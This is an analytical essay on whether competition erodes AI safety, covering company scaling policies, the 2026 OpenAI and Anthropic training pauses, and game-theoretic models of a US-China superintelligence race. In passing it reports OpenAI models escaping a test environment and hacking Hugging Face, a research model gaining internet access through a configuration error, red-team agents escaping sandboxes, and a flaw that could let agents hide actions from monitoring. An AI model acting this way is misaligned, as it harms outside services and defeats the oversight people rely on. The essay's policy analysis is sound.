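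A footnote in version 2.2 partly supports the defence. Anthropic wrote there that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another company passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. That exception applied only if a rival was behaving dangerously, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it is well ahead or its serious competitors are all careful. The critic is right that this is a large change, though the idea behind it was already in version 2.2.

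Version 3.0 changed what Anthropic promised, which may differ from what it does. Competition was not the only reason for the change. The company also says that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. The new version now requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and explain whether the benefits justify them. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' systems would pose similar risks anyway, its board and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

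### OpenAI's clause and the people who left

OpenAI has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which models need extra safeguards. In the April 2025 version, the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Like Anthropic's old footnote, the clause applies only after a rival has acted.

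In September 2026 OpenAI made a broader promise, to slow or stop whenever it found that going ahead "would pose an unacceptable safety risk". The promise has no explicit exception for competition, but the word "unacceptable" leaves room for one, because a manager who believes a competitor will soon release the same system may accept a risk that would otherwise have seemed too high.

Employees can see such decisions being made, and several have left in protest. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying the company was not pursuing superintelligence responsibly. Smith also lists William Saunders, Steve Adler and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in early 2026. Jacob Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose words that sound sensible for the press but express fear in private. Some OpenAI researchers who stayed had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition that July.

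This testimony is good evidence that people inside the companies believe the companies are moving too fast, but weaker evidence that competition is the cause. In the posts that Smith reproduces, neither Coxon nor Evan Hubinger identifies a test that a company skipped or shortened because of a rival. People who resign in protest are also not a random sample of the staff, though the staff who disagree with them have a financial stake in the company's success.

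### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services not named in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release. A second reason for the pause was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its later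 post *Path to Astra*.

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said it resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, so OpenAI repaired software and tightened its networks.

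Anthropic's delay came at the end of November and did not follow an incident. Amodei announced that the company would put off training its next model by six weeks (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). The company was moving well over 100 people from its training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

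| Company | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, some other research and product work | Two weeks; the largest run was on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | Tests of the company's own defences | 11 days |
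| Anthropic, November | No incident | Training of the next model | Smaller-scale research | Six weeks, with a possible extension in January |
| Anthropic, November | Systems for detecting misuse not yet good enough | General release of some frontier models | Use of models already on sale | Until those systems improve |

Both of OpenAI's pauses came after something had visibly gone wrong. A company in that position has commercial reasons to stop, because customers and regulators are watching and another attack could be ruinous. A superintelligence that hid its aims might give no such warning. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company will slow down for a danger it has not yet experienced.

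Since its September pause, OpenAI has also stopped giving its frontier models live internet access during training. They practise on stored copies of web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This probably makes it harder to teach them to use the web. A company that cared only about speed would have corrected the configuration error and resumed training as before.

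But OpenAI alone decided when it was safe enough to resume training. Three weeks after the restart, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

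### What caution cost

According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's essay of 30 November, the company's leaders say the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They also say they often make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

Any competitive loss from OpenAI's pause is hard to find in the results. By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google had released Gemini 4 Neon. Zvi, who writes the thezvi newsletter, reported that Astra matched Fable on Epoch's index of many capability tests. On a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis, Fable scored 65, Astra 62 and Neon 61. OpenAI was still in the leading group less than two months after it resumed training. Astra might have scored three points higher without the pause,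 but 11 days account for only a small part of the difference between two models. Early user reactions to Astra were unpromising, though the reasons may be unrelated to the pause. It is too early to say whether Anthropic's delay will let anyone overtake it.

These pauses were short compared with the American lead over China. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days total about 12 per cent of the average lead of seven months, and Anthropic's six weeks are about 20 per cent. The loss of progress was probably smaller, since much research continued. Six weeks is also about a ninth of the shortest slowdown that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. A company's willingness to give up a few weeks is weak evidence that it would give up a year.

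OpenAI also published an estimate that its new monitoring, which continues after a pause, uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the company monitored everything it does with a fixed amount of computing power, 100/120, or 83 per cent, would be left for the work itself. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that doubling computing power is worth a little over three months of progress, so this monitoring would set OpenAI back by just under a month.

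This matters because the race models depend on how much speed a company gains by dropping precautions. Dropping monitoring seems to save little time compared with a seven-month lead. The time saved may still matter a lot to companies that release similar models within weeks of each other, which would make competition among American companies a greater threat to monitoring than competition with China. Other precautions may slow companies far more. OpenAI says that securing its research environments has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure.

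### Racing to the top

Competition might also make companies safer. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. When someone accepts a job there because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it.

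The best public example of AI companies copying each other's caution is Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, which OpenAI's Altman soon matched. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies advocated similar steps across the industry in a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Players in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also tended to copy each other's caution. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given its evaluators all the access it promised.

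Rivals are most likely to copy a practice that takes little time. Anthropic's own policy, for example, commits it to matching a competitor's better safeguard only when this is no more burdensome for Anthropic, and does not necessarily commit it to delaying for that safeguard. If OpenAI or Google answered Anthropic's six-week delay with a delay of their own, that would be much better evidence for Amodei's theory than the spread of evaluators.

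Amodei also admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others and speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its competitors to do both. Spreading the industry's best safety practices could be worth some acceleration if they are enough to control a superintelligence. thezvi believes they are not, in which case companies will reach the dangerous stage sooner, and their safeguards will be better but still fail.

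### What the same company would do without rivals

Nobody can observe how Anthropic or OpenAI would act without competitors. The closest substitute is to compare what a company does voluntarily with what it wants everyone to do. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Business Today reports that Anthropic is meanwhile trying a 14-day wait. If competition explains the whole difference, it has shortened the wait by about four fifths.

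The comparison is rough. Anthropic's wait applies after it trains any model that improves on earlier ones, while the law would cover only large improvements, so the company's own waits would be more frequent but shorter. Anthropic also describes its 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. Asking for a strict law is also much easier for a company than obeying one. Still, this is unusually direct evidence, because the same people judged the same kind of danger with and without assuming that others would be bound.

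Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy makes a similar comparison between what every developer should do and what Anthropic promises to do itself. For models that could automate much of AI research, Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use a stolen model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, complete records of important development work and an outside review of its risk reports, but says it cannot guarantee that result alone.

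The public record does not show whether haste caused the Hugging Face attack. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run in which models could use tools. Managers might have left this gap because they were in a hurry, or because they misjudged where the danger lay. Internal documents could settle this. Competition would be a good explanation if engineers had asked for wider monitoring and someone had refused because it would delay a release. If nobody had thought of it, the company might have made the same mistake without any rivals.

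Outsiders could also compare many releases by how long the company spent on safety tests, which problems it left unsolved and how close its nearest competitor was at the time. If testing regularly became shorter or less thorough when a rival was about to release a better AI system, that would strongly support the race models. Researchers would have to allow for automation, since AI systems can now run in hours some tests that used to take people weeks. Companies publish their test results but seldom the dates and internal objections that such a study would need.

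Anthropic's future risk reports may provide some evidence on whether competition weakens safety. The company has promised that if it decides AI poses a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because others would cause that risk anyway, it will publish how it compared itself with competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. Such a report would be the company's own account of competition weakening safety.

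An earlier test will come in January 2027, when Anthropic decides whether to extend its training delay. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The decision would be most informative if OpenAI or Google had clearly moved ahead by then and Anthropic's safety work was unfinished. In that case, resuming training on schedule would fit the race models, while waiting longer would be the best evidence so far that a company can put safety first when it is behind.

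## Whether rivals could rationally hold back

A company that puts safety first while it is behind may lose customers, but a government may lose much more, and defenders of the race often say that no rational government would do it. They see the United States and China as being in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this view, summarizes it as the claim that the two countries want to stop but can't.

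Critics used the same argument against the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

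Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues quote that objection in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and try to show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the institute that published the statement, but the argument rests on a few formulas that readers can check.

### A game with the option to pause

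In the model, two states are trying to build superintelligence, and each chooses whether to race or pause. The result depends on five quantities:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is the front-runner's lead over the laggard. It is zero at parity.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so a loser gets nothing when *W* is 1.
- The cost of catastrophe, *C*, is what both states suffer if the winner loses control of its system. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than total defeat, which amounts to setting *C* at zero. Here it can be any size.
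- Uncertainty, *σ*, is how much luck affects who wins.
- The safety level, *s*, is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. (Earlier sections used the same letter for the chance of catastrophe if a country holds back.) A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. A state that races has 0.85, which means a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins.

A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s*₁ − (1 − *s*₁)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*₂(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*₂)*C*],

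where *s*₁ is its own safety level and *s*₂ is its rival's. The first bracket is the value of winning, allowing for the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe. The second is the value of losing, allowing for the chance that the rival's system does.

If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)). A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. With *s* = 0.85 and *σ* = 0.1, *B* is 1.5, so racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5. Two equal states each have an even chance of winning if they make the same choice, but if only one races, it wins 82 per cent of the time.

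### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Suppose that the states are equal, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and both are pausing. If one of them starts to race, its chance of a safe victory rises from 50 to 69 per cent, but there is now a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe where there was none. The temptation disappears once *C* reaches

(*W*/(1 − *s*))(1 − e^(−*B*))(0.5) − 1 ≈ 1.6.

A mutual pause is then stable, even without an enforcer.

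It is much harder to justify pausing while the rival races. A state that pauses anyway reduces its own chance of a safe victory from 42.5 to 18 per cent. In return, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the racing rival will probably win. The exchange is worthwhile only when *C* is at least

(*sW*/(1 − *s*))(e^*B* − 1)(0.5) − 1 ≈ 8.9.

The table shows what a state can expect at three values of *C*.

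| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better |

The race is therefore a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman call it, only between 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each state gains by defecting, as defenders of the race argue. Above 8.9, a state should stop even if its rival never does.

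The thresholds are easier to interpret as gambles. Suppose a state is certain to lose the race without a catastrophe, but could instead win with some risk of one. It would accept a risk of up to 39 per cent if its *C* is 1.6, but only up to 10 per cent if its *C* is 8.9. So two equal rivals can keep to a pause if neither would accept more than a 39 per cent risk of catastrophe to turn defeat into victory, and either should pause alone if it would not accept even a 10 per cent risk.

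If *W* is 0.7, the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning. This smaller advantage gives a state less reason to gamble, so a milder catastrophe is enough to make it hold back, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The limits expressed as gambles are still 39 and 10 per cent.

Luck matters even more. At *σ* = 0.2, with *W* back at 1, racing improves a state's odds much less, and the thresholds are 0.8 for a mutual pause and 2.2 for a unilateral one. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, though, one of the states always builds it, so *σ* only measures how unpredictable the winner is.

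### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into four groups, which they call worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because a catastrophe would be too damaging. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than a loss of control. The third world, Trust, is the trust dilemma. Subversion occurs only when one state is well ahead. The front-runner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because racing is its only real chance of winning.

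The table applies their formulas to three leads, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. The first column gives the front-runner's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Front-runner's chance | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (parity) | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
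| 88% | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

If the lead is the largest and *C* is 2, the front-runner behaves responsibly by pausing and the laggard takes advantage by racing. The laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both states pause. Racing raises this to 38 per cent, which is worth the added danger. The front-runner still has a 62 per cent chance if it pauses, and it would rather keep that than take a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for a somewhat better chance.

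Roussel and colleagues write that Preemption dominates near parity, where the temptation to sprint is greatest. Their formulas do not quite support this. Equal states can sustain a pause once *C* reaches 1.6, but if one state has a modest lead, *C* must reach 2.8, because the laggard has more to gain from cheating. At parity, a race remains possible over a wide range of costs but is the only stable outcome over a fairly narrow range.

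### Whether waiting makes anyone safer

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result with a simpler model. Two countries each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated speed. The first to succeed gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from a half to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

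A country that accelerates alone gains an extra (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game. For example, with *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the gain before subtracting *c* is 2.4. Setting *c* to 1 would not prevent a race, but with *c* at 4 both countries could keep to the baseline speed.

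In the RAND researchers' model, no value of the cost *c* can justify holding back alone, unlike in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Once its rival accelerates, a country incurs *c* whatever it does, so *c* doesn't affect its decision. The same is true in Tan's model. But the RAND researchers, unlike Tan, consider countries that have yet to choose. These countries can avoid *c* if both hold back, so restraint can be rational.

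Roussel and colleagues can justify a unilateral pause only because a pausing state may still win in their model. Their formulas treat a "pause" as a slower, completely safe way of building superintelligence, which beats a racing rival of equal ability one time in five or six. If a state under a moratorium instead builds nothing, the racer wins for certain. The state that stopped then expects −0.15*C*, whereas it would expect 0.425 − 0.15*C* if it raced too. The catastrophe term, 0.15*C*, cancels out again, so no disaster is bad enough to make stopping alone worthwhile.

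An agreement can still work under this stricter definition. If peace without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state, the same as the mutual pause in the original model, neither gains by breaking the moratorium once *C* is above about 2.3. The models therefore give good support to the idea that rational rivals could stop together. The case for stopping alone is much weaker, because the state that stops must make the world safer, perhaps by producing safety methods that its rival adopts or by giving the rival less reason to hurry.

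Holding back alone could also be the better choice if two racers were more dangerous than one. The RAND researchers assume that *c* is the same for one racer or two, but say a later model could change this. In the numerical example, a second racer would have to raise *c* by more than 2.4 for holding back alone to be better.

### What one round leaves out

In the basic versions of both models, countries choose only once. Abraham and colleagues also study a game in which countries choose again and again until someone builds AGI. Along the way, they receive smaller returns, such as income from better AI products. Cooperation is then possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and caution brings better returns in the meantime.

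In the example with a cost of 1, a country that accelerates alone gains a net 1.4 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival in each round is 5 per cent, mutual caution is stable when its payoff per round is 0.07 higher than that of accelerating alone, but the difference has to be 1.4 if the chance is 50 per cent. Caution probably wouldn't have the higher payoff, since a company that gets ahead usually sells more.

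The threat of retaliation relaxes this condition. If each country promises to accelerate permanently after the other cheats, and AGI is far enough off, caution only has to be better for each country than a race between them. This is more plausible, because such a race may cause expensive duplication and accidents without giving either side much advantage. But the threat deters nobody when the first successful act of cheating leaves no chance to retaliate. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while superintelligence was distant and hardest just before someone could build it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND study by Root (2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

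The 15 per cent risk in the model by Roussel and colleagues is an assumption. They base it on surveys, including the one by Katja Grace's team, but respondents were not asked how dangerous a race would be compared with a pause. The same number also determines how much faster a racing state goes. At parity, raising the risk to 30 per cent would lower the threshold for a mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.6 but raise the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 21. The first change makes sense, but the second happens only because Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that gives up twice as much safety gains twice as much speed.

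Both models have two players. In reality, several companies in each country compete, and a president may care more about the next election than about the national interest. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and expect additional countries to make a moratorium harder. They also assume the race ends when one state succeeds. If the loser still builds a careless system a year later, the winner's caution may not save anyone, unless the winner uses its superintelligence to stop the loser.

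Roussel and colleagues' analysis also omits an option between racing and pausing, such as Amodei's proposal to slow down without stopping. They only conjecture that such an option would be rational in a narrow range of cases.

### How much trust is enough

An agreement would first have to give each side enough confidence that the other was keeping it, and the models give rough thresholds for that confidence. At parity, with *W* = 1, a state with *C* at 2 should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to be pausing too. The threshold falls to 48 per cent when *C* is 3 and 20 per cent when it is 5. The RAND model has a simpler rule, in which the required probability is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the loss *c*. If the gain is 2.4 and *c* is 4, the threshold is 60 per cent.

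Verification and fear can therefore partly substitute for each other. Governments that dread a loss of control could accept inspections that miss much cheating, while governments that are only mildly worried would need near-certainty. This weakens the common objection that a treaty is pointless unless inspectors can catch everything. It does not answer Aschenbrenner's worry about a small secret programme, because a side that expects such a programme to succeed will think real restraint very unlikely.

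Roussel and colleagues leave the practical work of verification to others, citing *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025). Inspectors would have to check the computing power a rival rents abroad as well as the data centres on its territory. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Inspectors would also have to detect violations early enough for the other side to respond, which becomes harder as AI progress speeds up.

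### Two governments with different fears

Both governments also have to believe in the danger. Suppose two states are equal except that *C* is 5 for one and 1 for the other. The complacent state gains by racing whatever its rival does. The worried state knows this, and because 5 is below 8.9, it races too. One complacent government is therefore enough to prevent a pause that the other would have kept. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues stress the importance of both sides sharing an assessment of the risk and knowing that they share it.

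Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They point to more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, to the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that November, and to the government institutes for AI safety that followed. They also cite opinion polls:

| Poll | What Americans said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, April 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction | 43% |
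| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% |

The pollsters each asked a different question, so these polls do not show a trend. Roussel and colleagues say the Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the last figure, but Ipsos did not ask about a ban and conducted its poll more than two years earlier. The 64 per cent comes from an organisation that was campaigning for such a ban. That figure is good evidence that many Americans are uneasy about superintelligence, but very little evidence of how much they would give up to prevent it.

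In the models, *C* is also relative to victory, and it depends on the judgement of the people who decide. A voter can worry about extinction and still think that losing to China would be nearly as bad. In November 2026 Trump called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That suggests a low *C*, regardless of public opinion. Xi's warnings about a loss of control suggest a higher one, though he has not accepted any limit on Chinese development.

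### The country that is behind

The remaining difficulty is the laggard, which in this race is China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the model's terms, a pause that froze both countries in place would appeal least to China, which would have the most to gain from breaking it.

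One remedy is to make second place more valuable. When the leader has the largest lead in the table of worlds, the laggard will keep to a pause only if *C* is at least 3.6. If losing safely were worth half as much as winning, the threshold would fall to 1.3. Promises to share medicines, software or income from AI could lower the threshold, if China believed that a dominant winner would honor those promises.

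A treaty could instead set the same ceiling for both countries and let the laggard catch up to it. By the formulas, this is sometimes the better option. If *C* is 2, a large lead produces Subversion, in which the laggard cheats, while parity produces a trust dilemma, in which both can pause if each is confident enough in the other. The United States would have to give up its lead in return for an agreement that China had less reason to break. That conflicts with Amodei's plan, which treats the lead as protection in case China refuses to slow down. A compromise might let China approach the ceiling in stages, each after successful inspections.

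China might accept the concession and then race from a better position. This is a real danger in the model, because equal states race whenever trust fails. A common ceiling is worth offering only if verification can catch a breach before it becomes a lead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about a pause. They agreed to a new round of AI safety talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials argued that such talks would let Washington see more of China's advances and vulnerabilities. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert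 system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Five days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements from both capitals. They are nearly identical, but Beijing wrote "AI" where Washington wrote "SI" (super intelligence). Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the difference matters less than it seems to. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026".

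In a speech that month, reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. This could help with the second requirement of an agreement, a shared view of the danger, because engineers who compare test results may come to worry about the same things.

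The incident channel needs more preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably employ technical staff to handle them. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. As of 17 November, there was no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

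Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump also said they would create some shared safety mechanisms, but he did not describe them in the remarks quoted in TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

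TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the military understanding, or which operations count as major. Compliance would be hard to check in any case, because an outsider can see a missile launch but not whether an officer weighed the machine's advice or simply approved it. The understanding may reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it does not limit how capable either country makes its systems.

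By 3 December there was still no clear public sign that the November round of the AI dialogue had taken place as a separate meeting, or that the incident channel was working. Military contacts had gone further. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for talks on crisis communications, and a maritime group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Those talks concern dangers that both armed forces have managed for decades, using familiar procedures and assigned officers.

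A working incident channel could still make a later agreement more likely. If Beijing admitted that a Chinese system had escaped a test, or Washington promptly warned Beijing about something like the Hugging Face attack, the other government would learn that its rival took the danger seriously and would report bad news about itself. That would raise the confidence that cooperation in a trust dilemma depends on. But a government can report every accident honestly while racing as fast as it can. Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

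## When fear of losing can outweigh a chance of extinction

A government can have good reason to accept some added chance of extinction rather than lose the AI race. Whether it does depends on how much racing raises that chance, how much it lowers the chance that a rival wins, and how bad a rival's victory would be compared with everyone's death. Most people who argue about the race discuss only one of these factors.

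### The rule and three cases

Let *D* be the loss from a catastrophe that kills everyone and *L* the loss from a rival's victory, both relative to a future in which neither happens. The expected loss from a policy is its chance of catastrophe times *D*, plus its chance of a rival victory times *L*. Racing therefore beats an alternative only if

(added chance of catastrophe) × *D* < (reduced chance of rival victory) × *L*.

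Suppose racing brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 30 per cent chance that the rival wins. These figures are illustrative. Expert surveys cannot provide actual estimates to replace them because the surveys do not measure how much one country's choice would change the risk. The table compares racing with three alternatives.

| Alternative to racing | Catastrophe | Rival victory | Danger that racing adds | Rival victory that racing prevents | Race only if |
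| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holding back alone, if this makes the world safer | 10% | 50% | 5 points | 20 points | *D* is under 4*L* |
| Holding back alone, if this is futile | 15% | 50% | None | 20 points | Race whatever *D* is |
| An agreement with the rival | 3% | 40% | 12 points | 10 points | *D* is under 0.83*L* |

If holding back alone makes the world safer, racing is worthwhile only when 0.05*D* is less than 0.20*L*, which means *D* must be less than 4*L*. If holding back alone doesn't make the world safer, racing adds no danger, so any *L* above zero justifies it. Compared with an agreement, racing increases the danger more than it reduces the chance of defeat, so it is worthwhile only when 0.12*D* is less than 0.10*L*.

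These ratios can be read as gambles, like the thresholds in the model by Roussel and colleagues. A government should accept a chance of extinction of up to *L*/*D* to turn certain defeat into victory. This limit is 25 per cent at *D* = 4*L* and above 100 per cent at *D* = 0.83*L*. A government that turned down this agreement in order to race would have to think its rival's victory worse than the death of everyone on Earth.

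The same set of values can therefore favor racing over holding back alone, and an agreement over racing. If extinction is twice as bad as defeat, the expected loss is 0.60*L* from racing and 0.46*L* under the agreement. Holding back alone has an expected loss of 0.70*L* if it helps and 0.80*L* if it is futile.

The rule leaves out two things that could matter. First, it treats an American victory as harmless. Suppose that every future without a catastrophe or a Chinese victory is an American victory, and that one in ten of those leads to a dictatorship at home as bad as Chinese rule. The threshold of 4*L* then falls to 3.7*L*. Second, the rule ignores the harm of delay. AI that did what people wanted might cure diseases and slow ageing, and people would benefit from having it sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but lists this benefit among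 the arguments for it. If the delay under the agreement were as bad as a 2 per cent chance of extinction, the threshold of 0.83*L* would rise to *L*. Neither correction changes the thresholds much, but a longer delay or a higher chance of dictatorship would.

### Futility and the choice to negotiate

The futility reply is correct when a government cannot change the chance of catastrophe by holding back alone. Even if that government learned that extinction would be ten times worse than it had thought, its best choice on its own would still be to race.

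But the same government can also seek an agreement with its rival. An agreement would change what the rival does too, so the chance of catastrophe would no longer be fixed and *D* would matter again. Defenders of the race often argue that a country must race because restraint would be futile, which assumes that the only alternative to racing is to hold back alone.

Seeking an agreement can be worthwhile even if one is unlikely. Suppose that if talks fail, the country will race, and the time spent on talks will have raised the rival's chance of victory from 30 to 35 per cent. The attempt is still worthwhile if extinction is bad enough compared with defeat.

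| Chance that talks succeed | Seek an agreement if *D* is above |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.6*L* |
| 25% | 2.1*L* |
| 50% | 1.25*L* |
| 100% | 0.83*L* |

If a country loses nothing when an attempt fails, the threshold is 0.83*L* no matter how unlikely success is. This is realistic, because a country can keep working while its diplomats talk. A country that is pessimistic about talks therefore has a reason to keep working during them, but not a good reason to refuse them.

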